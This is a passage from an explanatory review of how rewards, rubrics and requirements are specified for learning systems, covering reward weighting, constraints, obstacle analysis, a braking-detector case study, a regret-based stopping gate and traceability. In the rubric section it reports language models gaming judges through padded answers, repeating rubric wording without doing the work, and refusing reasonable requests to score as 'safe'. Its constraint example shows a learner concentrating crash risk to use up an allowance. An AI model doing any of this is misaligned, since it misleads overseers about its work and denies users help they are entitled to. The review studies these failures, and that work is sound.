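| Fast | 60 km | 1 per 1,000 hours | 59.90 |

The fast policy scores higher even though it crashes ten times as often per hour. The careful policy would score higher only if the penalty were above about 11,100. Developers could work this out from the table, but they normally choose the weights before training, when they don't know what policies are possible or how often each would crash.

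*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative, the vector reward, which keeps a separate number for each objective. An auditor can then see that the fast car scored higher on distance and lower on safety. But developers still need a rule for comparing the two numbers before they can choose between the policies.

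### Ranks and limits

One such rule is to rank the objectives. Developers first keep only the policies with the fewest expected collisions, then choose the one among them that covers the most distance:

Π₁ = the policies that minimise expected collisions

Π₂ = the policies in Π₁ that maximise expected distance

No amount of distance can now make up for an extra collision. This rule selects the parked car, because driving always carries some risk. Developers can avoid that by tolerating a small risk, but they then have to specify how much.

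Constrained optimisation makes that amount explicit:

maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

E stands for the expected value, or average. For the car, the reward is distance, the cost is 1 for each collision, and d is the highest acceptable average number of collisions. This limit is easier to discuss than a penalty of 11,100 because people can compare a crash rate with that of human drivers. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) proposes constraints as a more direct way to specify behaviour, but concludes that no method of specifying rewards suits every application.

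Many training procedures enforce the limit by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward. They raise λ while the policy's cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. This again puts a penalty on collisions, but the procedure sets the penalty's weight using a limit that people chose.

A limit on the average rate of violations still permits some violations. Suppose developers allow one crash per 5,000 hours. The careful policy crashes half as often, so a learner that maximises distance can cover more of it by using up the rest of the allowance. If it drives fast for one hour in nine and carefully for the other eight, its average speed rises from 50 to about 51 kilometres per hour, and its crash rate rises to exactly one per 5,000 hours. If all the fast hours are in one neighbourhood, residents there face ten times the hourly risk that others do, and the car still meets its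 constraint.

Setting d to zero would rule this out, but would also bring back the parked car. Developers could instead set a separate limit for each neighbourhood, although the car could then concentrate its risk at certain times of day. An auditor therefore needs to know both the limit and what it is averaged over.

### Shi and Knox's process

Developers usually choose reward terms and weights by trial and error. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose a process that starts from a description of the task in ordinary language.

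Developers first list every objective they can think of. They then ask why each one matters, much as KAOS engineers do to find parent goals, and keep asking until they reach what Shi and Knox call fundamental objectives. For example, avoiding traffic and construction are both ways to minimise travel time, and avoiding tolls is a way to minimise cost.

They then choose outcome variables, which are measurable proxies for the fundamental objectives. Trip duration in seconds can stand for time, and a satisfaction score for passenger comfort. If a learner could game a proxy, Shi and Knox suggest using several different proxies, so that the learner can score well on all of them only by coming close to the real objective.

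Their proxy for collisions is peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). It would register a violent crash, but the assumption that it matches real collisions is false, because it would also register an emergency stop that saves a pedestrian and might miss a slow collision with a cyclist.

The list of outcome variables is usually longer than developers want, and some variables are expensive to measure. Shi and Knox therefore draw a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it affects. A variable counts as covered if developers select it, or if it has causes in the graph and all of them are covered. The task is to cover every variable that matters at the lowest total cost.

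For example, suppose measuring passenger satisfaction costs 5 units and measuring wear on the car costs 4. Both depend on how abruptly the car moves, which costs 1 unit to measure, and how rough the road is, which costs 2. Measuring these two causes covers both effects and costs 3 units instead of 9.

Shi and Knox prove that a selection is valid exactly when it blocks every path from a variable with no causes to a variable that matters. Finding the lowest-cost valid selection is therefore a minimum-cut problem, like finding the cheapest set of pipes to close so that no water gets from one side of a network to the other. Standard algorithms solve such problems efficiently.

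The result can be wrong if the graph is incomplete. Passengers also dislike a cold cabin. If nobody drew an arrow from cabin temperature to satisfaction, the algorithm would still report satisfaction as covered, and the car could save energy by turning off the heating. Measuring satisfaction directly would reveal the problem.

The last step is to find the weights by asking someone to compare imaginary outcomes. The reward is linear:

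R(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a selected variable. Suppose the only variables are time and tolls, and a passenger would rather pay $5 than spend another ten minutes in the car. A minute is then worth more than 50 cents to the passenger. If the same passenger would not pay $8 to save ten minutes, a minute is worth less than 80 cents. Each answer rules out some of the possible weights, and the method picks each question to rule out a large share of those that remain. The method needs on the order of n log κ questions, where n is the number of variables and κ grows with the precision required.

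| Step | What is proved | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing objectives and outcome variables | Nothing | Every fundamental objective has adequate measurable proxies |
| Selecting reward terms | The cheapest cover is a minimum cut | Developers know the causal graph and the costs |
| Fitting weights | The bound on the number of questions, taken from earlier work on optimisation | A linear reward is adequate, and the answers reflect what people want |

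Shi and Knox report no experiments, so it is not yet known whether people who follow the process design better rewards than experts who adjust weights by hand. They expect the process to reduce reward hacking because the reward terms come from people's objectives rather than from guesses about useful intermediate behaviour. That is reasonable, but the selection step can replace an outcome with its causes, which may reintroduce such guesses.

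They also guarantee that the answers never contradict each other, because each question cuts through the middle of the remaining weights and either answer leaves some of them. But a mistaken answer would permanently discard the right weights, and no later contradiction would reveal the mistake. An auditor could catch some errors by repeating a few questions, but the method is designed to avoid repetition.

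A linear reward cannot express a refusal to trade one goal for another. Suppose someone says that no amount of time saved by a car would justify a collision. If the reward gives time any positive weight, a large enough saving will outweigh the collision penalty, but with zero weight on time, the car has no reason to hurry.

### Safety first, then the target, then comfort

An earlier method avoids asking for weights. Berducci, Aguilar and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Potential-based Reward Shaping from Task Specifications*, generate a reward from requirements that engineers write with four operators:

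- **Ensure** a condition throughout, such as staying clear of the walls of a racetrack. These are safety requirements.
- **Achieve** a condition once, such as completing a lap, or **conquer** it, which means reaching it and keeping it. Each task has one such target.
- **Encourage** a condition as often as possible, such as gentle steering. These are comfort requirements.

Safety ranks above the target, and the target above comfort. In each state s, every requirement gets a score from 0 to 1. The method multiplies that score by the scores of all higher-ranking requirements and adds up the results:

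Ψ(s) = Σ (score of the requirement × scores of all requirements ranked above it)

A car that has completed 40% of a lap and meets its one safety requirement and all five comfort requirements scores 3.4, made up of 1 for safety, 0.4 for the target, and 0.4 for each comfort requirement. If the car touches a wall, the safety score falls to 0 and so does everything multiplied by it, so good steering cannot make up for a crash the way it could in a weighted sum.

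The learner does not receive Ψ itself. It receives a basic reward R, which is 1 when the target is met and 0 otherwise, plus the change in Ψ:

R′ = R + Ψ(next state) − Ψ(current state)

Engineers call this potential-based shaping. It gives the learner frequent feedback without changing which policy is best. Over a whole episode, the added terms cancel except for the first and last values of Ψ. If Ψ is set to zero when an episode ends, shaping changes the total reward by the same amount for every policy that starts from the same state.

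This guarantee means that the best policy under R′ is also best under R. Because R rewards only the target, a smooth lap and a jerky lap are equally good under it. Safety affects the reward under R only because a crash ends the episode before the car can finish. The ranking helps the learner find a good policy, but it doesn't change which policy is best.

Berducci and colleagues tested their method on five simulated tasks, including driving, landing a spacecraft and walking, and tried the driving policies on small race cars. The method learned faster than the alternatives and produced more comfortable behaviour, although the proof does not guarantee the gain in comfort. This is more practical evidence than Shi and Knox offer.

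A separate measure for comparing policies gives 1 point for safety, ½ for reaching the target and up to ¼ for comfort. An unsafe car can never outscore a safe one in a single episode, but it can on average. Leaving comfort aside, a car that reaches the target safely in 80% of episodes and crashes in the rest averages 1.2, while a car that never crashes and never reaches the target averages 1.0. So even a measure that puts safety first in each episode can let other goals outweigh safety when it is averaged over many episodes.

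### Tasks that no reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, however carefully developers choose the weights. Markov rewards are the standard kind, and depend only on what is happening now.

One of their examples is a robot on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever it is. A smaller case shows the difficulty. Suppose a warehouse robot passes through two aisles and may keep left in both or right in both, but must not mix them. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards for each aisle. The two mixed tours contain the same four choices as the two consistent tours, so both pairs have the same combined reward, and the mixed tours cannot both score below the consistent ones.

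Developers can solve this by adding the side the robot chose in the first aisle to its record of the current state. The reward can then penalise a switch, so the limit depends on what the state includes.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a Markov reward can make every policy in a set optimal, and no others, only if the set can be described by listing the acceptable actions in each state separately. So no Markov reward can make choosing at random the only optimal policy. For example, if rock, paper and scissors are equally good moves, always playing rock is just as good as playing each with equal probability.

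Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that takes a small environment and a list of acceptable policies, and either constructs a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They tried it on random tasks, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting no reward could express some tasks. The algorithm is efficient, but it needs a list of every acceptable policy, which nobody could write for a car.

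Their most useful result for an audit is that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Developers therefore need to know where the system will operate before they can be sure that a reward expresses the task. In terms of the satisfaction argument, the reward depends on the domain assumptions, D, even though none of them appears in its formula.

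Not all of the counterexamples matter in practice. In one, the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state that the system never reaches. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) interprets a preference between policies as a preference between the outcomes they produce. These two policies produce the same outcomes, so on that reading there is no preference for a reward to express. A requirements engineer would probably agree, since requirements concern what happens in the world.

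### "Eventually" and "always"

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) considers goals written in temporal logic, a formal notation for statements such as "the robot eventually delivers the parcel" and "the robot always avoids people". The best policy is the one most likely to make the statement true. The paper examines whether developers who don't know the probabilities of events in the environment can replace such a goal with a reward that leads to the same policy.

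The most common kind of reward cannot guarantee that a learner will choose the route most likely to succeed. Most training methods discount later rewards, so a reward t steps away counts for only γᵗ of its value, where γ is slightly below 1. Suppose a delivery earns 1 point and γ is 0.99. A safe route always succeeds but takes 200 steps, so it is worth 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. A risky route takes 10 steps and succeeds half the time, so it is worth about 0.45 on average. The learner therefore gets more reward for taking the risky route, even though it should take the safe one.

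Raising γ to 0.9999 solves the problem for these routes, because the safe one is then worth 0.98 and the risky one 0.50. But if the safe route took 20,000 steps, the risky one would again be worth more. Alur and colleagues prove that no discounted reward, even one with a memory, gives the right policy for all possible probabilities. A developer who picks γ is making an assumption about how long success will take, and that assumption belongs in D with the others.

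Rewards averaged over unlimited time can express both "eventually" and "always", provided the reward function keeps track of what has already happened. But when a goal must hold forever, a robot may not be able to learn from trials which choices satisfy it. For example, if one door never fails and another fails once in a million uses, only the first is acceptable, because the second is certain to fail over unlimited time. A robot that tries each door a thousand times will probably see no failures and be unable to tell them apart.

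Alur and colleagues use this kind of sensitivity to prove two limits. No learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy for every safety goal within a number of mistakes fixed in advance. Developers also cannot convert such goals step by step into discounted rewards and be sure that a policy nearly optimal for the reward is nearly optimal for the goal. This matters because training rarely finds the exact optimum.

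A time limit makes the goal much less fragile. If the robot only has to avoid failure for 10,000 uses, it succeeds about 99% of the time with the second door, so confusing the two doors makes little difference. This is another reason for the deadlines that Letier and van Lamsweerde require.

### Rewards written in words

Developers may be unable to measure what they want from a language model, since no sensor detects whether an answer is helpful. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes how developers have responded by writing their criteria in ordinary language. In an early example from 2024, OpenAI's rule-based rewards showed that natural-language rules could be combined and used directly as a reward for safe behaviour.

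A rubric is a list of such criteria. Typically, another language model acts as judge and scores the answer on each criterion, and the training software combines the scores:

r = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

This is a weighted sum again, but people can read its terms. If a medical answer gets a low score, an auditor can see that the judge found the answer didn't advise calling an ambulance. A reward model trained on human ratings would give the auditor only a number.

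Ordinary language also leaves room for interpretation. Shan and Shao identify three ways in which models exploit it:

- **Verbosity.** A model pads its answers to satisfy a criterion such as "complete".
- **Criterion bleeding.** It satisfies one criterion at the expense of another, for example by refusing reasonable requests in order to be "safe".
- **Surface matching.** It repeats the rubric's words, such as "I have ensured safety", without doing what they describe.

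Shan and Shao present this classification as their own synthesis of earlier work, not as an established finding. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides more specific evidence from cases where a judge wrongly gave credit. According to Shan and Shao, the judge credited answers that met only some parts of a compound criterion in 36% of these cases, credited claims that the answer only implied in 35%, and accepted something related but different in 29%. Developers could prevent some of these errors by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

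Even with a perfect judge, a rubric can omit things that matter. In that study's medical rubrics, about 90% of the weight was on statements that an answer should contain. A model can collect those points with long answers full of claims and lose little for errors or irrelevant material. It can also earn safety points by adding a standard sentence about consulting a doctor.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trains small language models on medical rubrics to test whether the weighted sum itself does harm. It scores their answers on coverage, which is how well they meet criteria like those used in training. It also scores them on appropriateness, which is how well they meet separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. For the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In one answer, the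 advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters.

The explanation is the same as for the car. A model may have difficulty judging whether a patient needs urgent care, but it can easily add a reminder to drink water. If both earn the same points, the reminder is the easier way to score.

The researchers could detect this incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how the reward changed. They compared the ordinary weighted sum with their own method, ProRubric, which sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels the credit if, for instance, the answer delays urgent care.

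| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so under the weighted sum the penalty for deleting the key advice was no larger than noise. ProRubric restores some of the logic of an AND-refinement, because an answer that misses one criterion in a group gets no points for the others in that group. But it still adds the groups' scores together, so on these figures an answer that dropped the key advice and named one more item would get the same reward as before.

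After training with ProRubric, the smaller model scored 36.8 for appropriateness, well above 26.0 but still far below the untrained model. Shortening the answers from ordinary rubric training by 42% made no difference, which suggests that length was not the cause. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Another language model, rather than doctors, scored the answers. The harm was not universal, since judges who saw no rubric preferred the models trained on the weighted sum in creative writing and dialogue.

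Other methods change the criteria rather than how the criteria are combined. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the model cannot keep optimising for the same list. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while trying to preserve what the original rubric was meant to require. With either of the last two methods, an auditor who has only the final rubric cannot tell which criteria the model was scored on when it learned a particular habit.

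## Searching for conditions that defeat a goal

Goal trees, reward functions and rubrics all rest on assumptions, and writing an assumption down does not reveal how it could fail. Engineers tend to assume that everyone and everything will behave as expected. Similarly, a journal's editors assume that reviewers will send their reports within four weeks, and an ambulance service assumes that an ambulance sent to an incident will arrive. *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde and Letier, 2000) sets out a formal method for finding how such goals and assumptions could fail while engineers can still change the design.

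### What counts as an obstacle

Let G be a goal or an assumption, and Dom what engineers know about the world. A condition O is an obstacle to G if it passes two tests:

- **Obstruction:** O, Dom ⊨ ¬G. If O occurs, G fails (¬ means "not").
- **Feasibility:** O, Dom ⊭ false. Nothing known about the world rules O out.

In the patient monitor, a heart that stops beside a loud pump is an obstacle to the assumption that the sensor's reading will fall.

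The feasibility test removes failures that can't happen. Suppose an alarm must sound whenever a device is running and its pressure is too low. An alarm that stays silent during start-up would defeat this goal only if the device could be starting up and running at the same time. If it can't, engineers can ignore that case.

A list of obstacles is complete if G is certain to hold whenever none of them occurs:

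¬O₁, …, ¬Oₙ, Dom ⊨ G

Whether a list of obstacles is complete depends on what the engineers know. Van Lamsweerde and Letier illustrate this with the assumption that a plane moving on the runway has turning wheels. The wheels can turn only if they are out, not blocked and not aquaplaning, so failing any of these three conditions is an obstacle. The list is complete only if the three conditions are enough to make the wheels turn. At Warsaw they were not, because the left wheels met all three but were still in the air while the plane rolled on its right wheels.

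### Working backwards from failure

Engineers can derive obstacles by assuming that a goal has failed and asking what would explain the failure. For example, if the goal is that an incident is eventually resolved once an ambulance is on the scene, they would ask why an incident might never be resolved even though an ambulance had arrived.

1. Negate the goal. An ambulance is on the scene, but the incident is never resolved.
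2. Find something that the desired outcome requires. An incident is resolved only if injured people receive the care they need.
3. Put the failure of that requirement in place of the failed outcome. An ambulance is on the scene, but an injured person never receives the care they need.
4. Repeat. Care requires equipment, so one obstacle is that the ambulance does not carry the right equipment.

Resolving the incident also requires a hospital to admit the injured, which starts another branch. Engineers stop when they can easily judge whether a condition could occur and what to do about it. Van Lamsweerde and Letier recommend starting from the smallest goals in the tree, because it is easier to think of ways to break a specific goal. If a goal requires two conditions to always occur together, negating it gives two obstacles: the first condition without the second, and the second without the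 first. This is how the method exposes the air-conditioning problem in the automatic handbrake.

A quicker but less rigorous method is to work through a checklist of possible problems. For example, information an agent needs may be missing, late, out of date or in the wrong units, or the agent may confuse it with something else.

*Generating Obstacle Conditions for Requirements Completeness* (Alrajeh, Kramer and colleagues, 2012) automates much of the search. As van Lamsweerde describes the technique, a program explores the behaviours that the domain description allows and finds one that breaks the goal and one that meets it. In an ambulance example, the goal fails when the system allocates an ambulance and the crew ignores the call. A second program generalises from the two behaviours and proposes the obstacle "the crew does not respond". An engineer accepts or rejects the proposal, and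 the search continues with that obstacle ruled out until no failures remain. The final list is complete only relative to the domain description, so it could have the same gap as the runway list.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tried their own method on London's computerised ambulance dispatch system, which failed in October 1992 and again that November. The obstacles they derived covered the problems that had occurred and many others that had not. However, they had reconstructed the system's goals from the official inquiry's report, so they already knew what had gone wrong. Analysing a system before it fails would be a stronger test.

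### How likely and how serious

A thorough search can produce more obstacles than anyone can deal with, so engineers estimate how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Van Lamsweerde illustrates the calculation with an ambulance that must reach an incident in time. Suppose the crew is in an unfamiliar area in 20% of cases and the GPS fails in 10%. If both happen, the crew gets lost 95% of the time. Treating the two as independent gives

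P(lost) = 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019

The ambulance may also get stuck in traffic (2%) or break down (0.5%). Each of these problems nearly always makes it late, with probabilities of 0.99 for getting lost, 0.98 for traffic and 1 for a breakdown. The chance that at least one of them does so is

P(late) = 1 − (1 − 0.019 × 0.99)(1 − 0.02 × 0.98)(1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.043

Engineers then carry this figure up the goal tree and combine it with other possible failures, such as not allocating an ambulance. In this example, the top goal holds in 92.8% of cases. The official standard requires 95%, so the severity of the violation is 2.2 percentage points.

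The calculation can also show whether a repair is worth making. If better navigation kept every crew from getting lost, the top goal would hold in about 94.6% of cases, which is still below the standard.

These results are only as good as the estimates behind them. Cailliau (2018), in *Software Requirements Engineering*, distinguishes the chance that a sensor breaks from uncertainty about that chance. A better sensor lowers the chance of failure, while more data reduces the uncertainty about it. Cailliau therefore asks experts to give a margin of uncertainty with each estimate and also carries the margins up the tree. Even good historical data may mislead when the system is a learner that seeks out gaps, because a once-rare obstacle can become routine.

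### Ways to resolve an obstacle

One obstacle in the London system was that an ambulance crew sometimes took a different vehicle from the one the software had allocated. The software then had a false record of which ambulances were free. Van Lamsweerde and Letier report that many of the failures in 1992 came from handling this obstacle badly. They use it to illustrate several tactics:

| Tactic | Possible change |
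|---|---|
| Substitute the goal and reassign responsibility | The software asks a station for an ambulance, and the crews choose which one |
| Prevent the obstacle | A device at the station stops any ambulance without an order from leaving |
| Transform the domain | The printed order leaves out the location, which appears only on a screen inside the allocated ambulance |
| Reduce the obstacle | Managers reward crews who take the right ambulance |
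| Mitigate the consequences | The crew reports the swap by radio, and an operator corrects the record |

For other obstacles, engineers can restore the goal or weaken it. If an ambulance gets lost, the service can send another one that is closer. If an ambulance may break down, engineers can weaken the goal to "the ambulance arrives unless it breaks down". The weaker goal no longer guarantees its parent goal, so they must also weaken the parent or strengthen another subgoal, for example by requiring the service to send an ambulance that will not break down. An auditor should check that they did so, because weakening the first goal only removes the obstacle from the model and doesn't help any patients.

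A repair can also create new obstacles. For example, leaving the location off the printed order is risky if the screens are unreliable. Engineers therefore have to repeat the analysis after each change until they can accept the obstacles that remain.

### Starting from a learned detector's failures

Working backwards from a goal requires statements of what it depends on, and nobody has a list of what a neural network needs to recognise a child. Bennaceur and colleagues therefore start from observed failures and infer the obstacles. They call their framework REAL, for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail", and demonstrate it on their automatic braking system.

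The method starts with a grammar of possible scenes, each combining an actor, an environment and a behaviour, such as a child crossing from left to right in fog. An evolutionary search then generates scenes, runs them in the driving simulator CARLA, and favours those in which the car hits someone, brakes late or brakes unnecessarily.

Next, a filter discards scenes that are physically implausible or outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. A failure counts only if both of these are true:

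- D(θ), S ⊭ R: the system violates the requirement in the scene with settings θ.
- Φ(D(θ)) = true: the scene is admissible.

A collision in extreme fog shows that nobody had properly defined the system's limits, while fog at 50% of the simulator's scale is a condition the car could plausibly meet. Filtering out absurd scenes saves engineers effort, but whoever sets the filter also decides which collisions count. An auditor should therefore also see the discarded failures and check that nobody narrowed the limits after seeing the results.

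The detector was a small version of YOLOv5, a standard image-recognition model, trained on a general collection of photographs. The reported experiments changed a few features of the scene at a time:

| What varied | Runs | Main failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, clothing, direction and place | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | Not stated | Children consistently missed |
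| Distance and direction | 15 per combination, for each type of pedestrian | Failures at short distance |
| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 for each type of pedestrian | Children unreliable, and late braking for an adult in bright clothing |
| 50% fog | 5 for each type of pedestrian | Children always missed, adults sometimes detected late |

Bennaceur and colleagues grouped the failures by hand into three obstacles: small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background, and poor visibility. These do not all have the same origin. Fog contradicts the domain assumption that pedestrians are visible, whereas a child in clear weather is consistent with the assumptions about the road, since children do cross roads and the camera can see them. The child is an obstacle only because of how this detector behaves, so the failure originates in the learned policy.

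### Several repairs for one failure

The team then tried repairs at four levels: the model, its data, the surrounding system and the requirements.

| Level | Repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A larger version of the detector | Accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, time per image rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds, and failures continued at short distance |
| Data | Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenes fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
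| Data | Further training with 50 labelled failures | Confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| System | Partial braking from 30% confidence, full braking above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |
| Requirements | Explicit limits for visibility, delay and confidence | No measured outcome |

Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger model's failures to its extra processing time. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels only about 2 centimetres in 1.6 milliseconds, so a delay on one image could hardly cause a collision. The delay may have built up over many images, or the failures may have had another cause.

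Training on 1,000 examples worked best, but the examples came from a dataset made with CARLA, the simulator the team also used for testing. The original detector had learned from photographs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning what simulated children look like, which would not help on a real road. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the original detector had done better on simulated adults. A test with photographs of real children would help separate this effect from a general improvement in detecting children.

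Cautious braking needed no retraining, but its 8% collision rate comes from only 2 collisions in 25 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 26%. Braking at 30% confidence should also make the car slow down more often for things that are not people, and the team gives no figure for this. An earlier change to the model and its thresholds had led to fewer missed children but more unnecessary braking.

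Two quite different repairs each solved the problem of missed children, because a collision requires both a weak detection and a controller that ignores weak detections. As in the Warsaw case, a repair's success does not show where the failure originated.

An unsuccessful repair doesn't reliably show where a failure originates either. Fifty examples hardly helped but 1,000 did, so it would have been wrong to conclude from the first result that the data were adequate.

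The choice of repair therefore depends on cost, side effects and how many obstacles each one removes. Further training dealt with both children and fog. Cautious braking also prevented the failures with adults in bright clothing and may protect against weak detections that nobody has thought to test. Changing the requirements makes collisions less likely only if somebody also keeps the car out of the excluded conditions.

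Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They used one simulator and one simplified system, without real stakeholders. They did not compare REAL with another process, so the results do not show that engineers using it would find or fix more problems. Further training is a standard technique, and REAL's contribution is to link that training to a recorded obstacle and the requirement the obstacle threatens.

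The search covers only what the grammar can express. A dog in the road or a pedestrian who falls would require new entries. If Uber's engineers had written a grammar in which people cross only at marked crossings, the search could not have produced the crash in Tempe. Repeated repairs may also never produce a system that meets its requirements, because fixing one failure can cause another.

### Deciding when an agent should stop

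Any search will miss some obstacles, so engineers may also want a system to detect problems while it runs. In *Regret Dominates Surprise*, Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) propose a gate that decides whether an AI agent should continue, proceed more carefully or hand over to a person. Designers set the gate's thresholds in advance and link each response to an obstacle in a KAOS goal model.

The gate uses two signals. Surprise is 1 if an observation differs by more than a set margin from every outcome the designers anticipated, and 0 otherwise. Regret is an index from 0 to 1 that the gate calculates from records of how people respond to the agent:

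regret = min(1, P × S / T)

- **P = 0.1 × e^(0.15n)** grows with n, the number of recent prompts from the agent.
- **S = 0.5L + 0.3R + 0.2A** combines how slowly the person responds (L), how often they refuse (R) and how often they abandon the interaction (A).
- **T** stands for the person's remaining trust. It starts at 1 and shrinks after each action by 5% of the current regret.

In the paper's example, an agent reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident takes 15 seconds to respond instead of the expected 5, so L is 3. With R at 0.2 and A at 0.1, S is 1.58. After two unanswered prompts, with T at 0.8, regret is about 0.27. After five unanswered prompts, with T at 0.6, regret is about 0.56. A sixth would raise it to about 0.65, above the standard threshold of 0.6.

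| Regret | Surprise | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | No | Continue, and log anything unusual |
| Below 0.6 | Yes | Slow down, gather more information or notify someone |
| 0.6 up to the critical threshold | Either | Interrupt the task or switch to a safe mode |
| At or above the critical threshold (0.8 in some tests) | Either | Hand over to a person or an emergency service |

High regret triggers a response even without surprise. This is meant to cover a frozen sensor, which would never report anything surprising.

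The regret formula measures friction between the agent and the user. It does not compare what the agent did with what it could have done, although Almohammadi and colleagues define regret as that comparison and want designers to discuss such comparisons in workshops. The formula therefore uses friction as a proxy for danger. This proxy is flawed because a resident who cheerfully and promptly agrees to a harmful suggestion produces a low score.

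The team tested the gate in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. At every step there was a 70% chance of friction and a 20% chance of surprise. The main results concern runs with a frozen sensor:

| Version | Runs ending in silent failure | Average steps before intervening |
|---|---|---|
| Full gate | 0% | 4.1 |
| Gate with trust held constant | 34% | 28.7 |
| Surprise alone | 96% | 72.0 |

The result provides little evidence about safety in practice. A gate that relies on surprise is bound to do badly when the sensor is frozen. The full gate responds to friction, which is plentiful in the simulation, but the simulation does not test whether real danger comes with friction. The simulation was more informative about the threshold at which protective responses begin. When this was 0.8 instead of 0.6, the gate broke some of its own safety rules in almost every run.

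To test the gate with actual language models, Almohammadi and colleagues used 208 scenarios from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with tools, such as posting a fake video as authentic. They recorded how seven models behaved, then calculated which tasks the gate would have stopped. Only two models improved noticeably. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from blocking 175 scenarios (84.1%) to 189 (90.9%), and GPT-OSS-120B went from 95.5% to 100%. The other five refused fewer than 7% of the tasks, and the gate changed their scores by at most 0.6 percentage points.

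Almohammadi and colleagues conclude that the gate strengthens a model's existing safety training but cannot replace it. They suggest that the weaker models completed the harmful tasks before regret reached the threshold. But those models received only text prompts and had no tools, so they could not have carried out the tasks. The team scored them by searching their answers for phrases such as "I cannot", and counted "I do not have access to those tools" as compliance. The difference between the two groups may therefore come partly from the testing method.

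For Claude, the team also gave the gate each task's category of harm. An agent in use would have to recognise the category itself, which is much of the problem. The team replaced the user's response time with a severity weight for each category, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 4 for copyright. With these weights, and no refusals or abandoned interactions, the formula reaches 0.6 at the second tool call of a cybercrime task and the seventh of a copyright task.

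All 208 scenarios were harmful, so the test could not show how often the gate would interrupt legitimate work. Regret rises with every step the gate counts, so a long but harmless task could also cross the threshold.

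## Tracing a reward or rule from purpose to behaviour

Obstacle analysis gives engineers a list of things that could go wrong and repairs for some of them. Anyone who later wants to remove a repair or explain an accident has to find out what the repair was for. Engineers make this possible by recording trace links, each of which connects two items, such as a goal and the reward term that serves it. Traceability is the ability to follow these links through a project.

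### Links in both directions

Engineers follow links forward to find what a decision affects, and backward to find where something came from. Suppose the coding agent's developers decide that it may edit tests when a user asks. They can follow forward links to the reward terms, file permissions and checks that depend on it never editing tests. If they find an odd penalty in the reward function, they can follow a backward link to the goal behind it. If there is no such link, they can ask whether the penalty should be there.

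In *An Analysis of the Requirements Traceability Problem* (1994), Gotel and Finkelstein distinguished two kinds of traceability, post-RS and pre-RS. RS here means the document that lists the requirements, not the S of the satisfaction argument. Post-RS traceability connects a written requirement forward to the design, code and tests that came out of it. Pre-RS traceability connects it back to the people who asked for it and their reasons. From studies involving over 100 practitioners, they concluded that most of the problems blamed on poor traceability came from weak pre-RS tracing. This is plausible because an engineer can reread code that nobody linked to a requirement, but a conversation with a customer is lost unless someone took notes.

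Jarke (1998) distinguishes four kinds of link, two on each side of the requirement. For the coding agent they might look like this:

| Link | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| From needs forward to the requirement | The shop starts selling abroad, so its rules on sales tax need another look | Reassessing requirements when needs or technical assumptions change |
| From the requirement back to needs | The record of who wanted the ban on editing tests, and why | Checking that the requirement is right, above all when people disagree about it |
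| From the requirement forward to the design | The ban on tampering leads to the hidden copy of the tests | Assigning responsibility and working out what a change affects |
| From the design back to the requirement | The reward for passing tests leads to "do what the user asked" | Checking compliance |

### What the links are worth

People recommended traceability for years before anyone measured whether it helped. Mäder and Egyed, in *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2016), report a controlled experiment in which 71 people repeated real maintenance tasks from two existing software projects, with trace links for half of the tasks. They sketched their solutions on paper so that the results would depend on understanding the problem, not on programming skill. With links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

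These are large gains, but the participants received the links ready-made, so the 24% doesn't include the time it takes to create the links and keep them correct. The tasks also involved ordinary software, where a link can lead from a requirement to the code that implements it. Nobody can point to the part of a neural network that implements a rule, so for a learned system the links have to lead to rewards, data and tests. No comparable experiment shows how much those links help.

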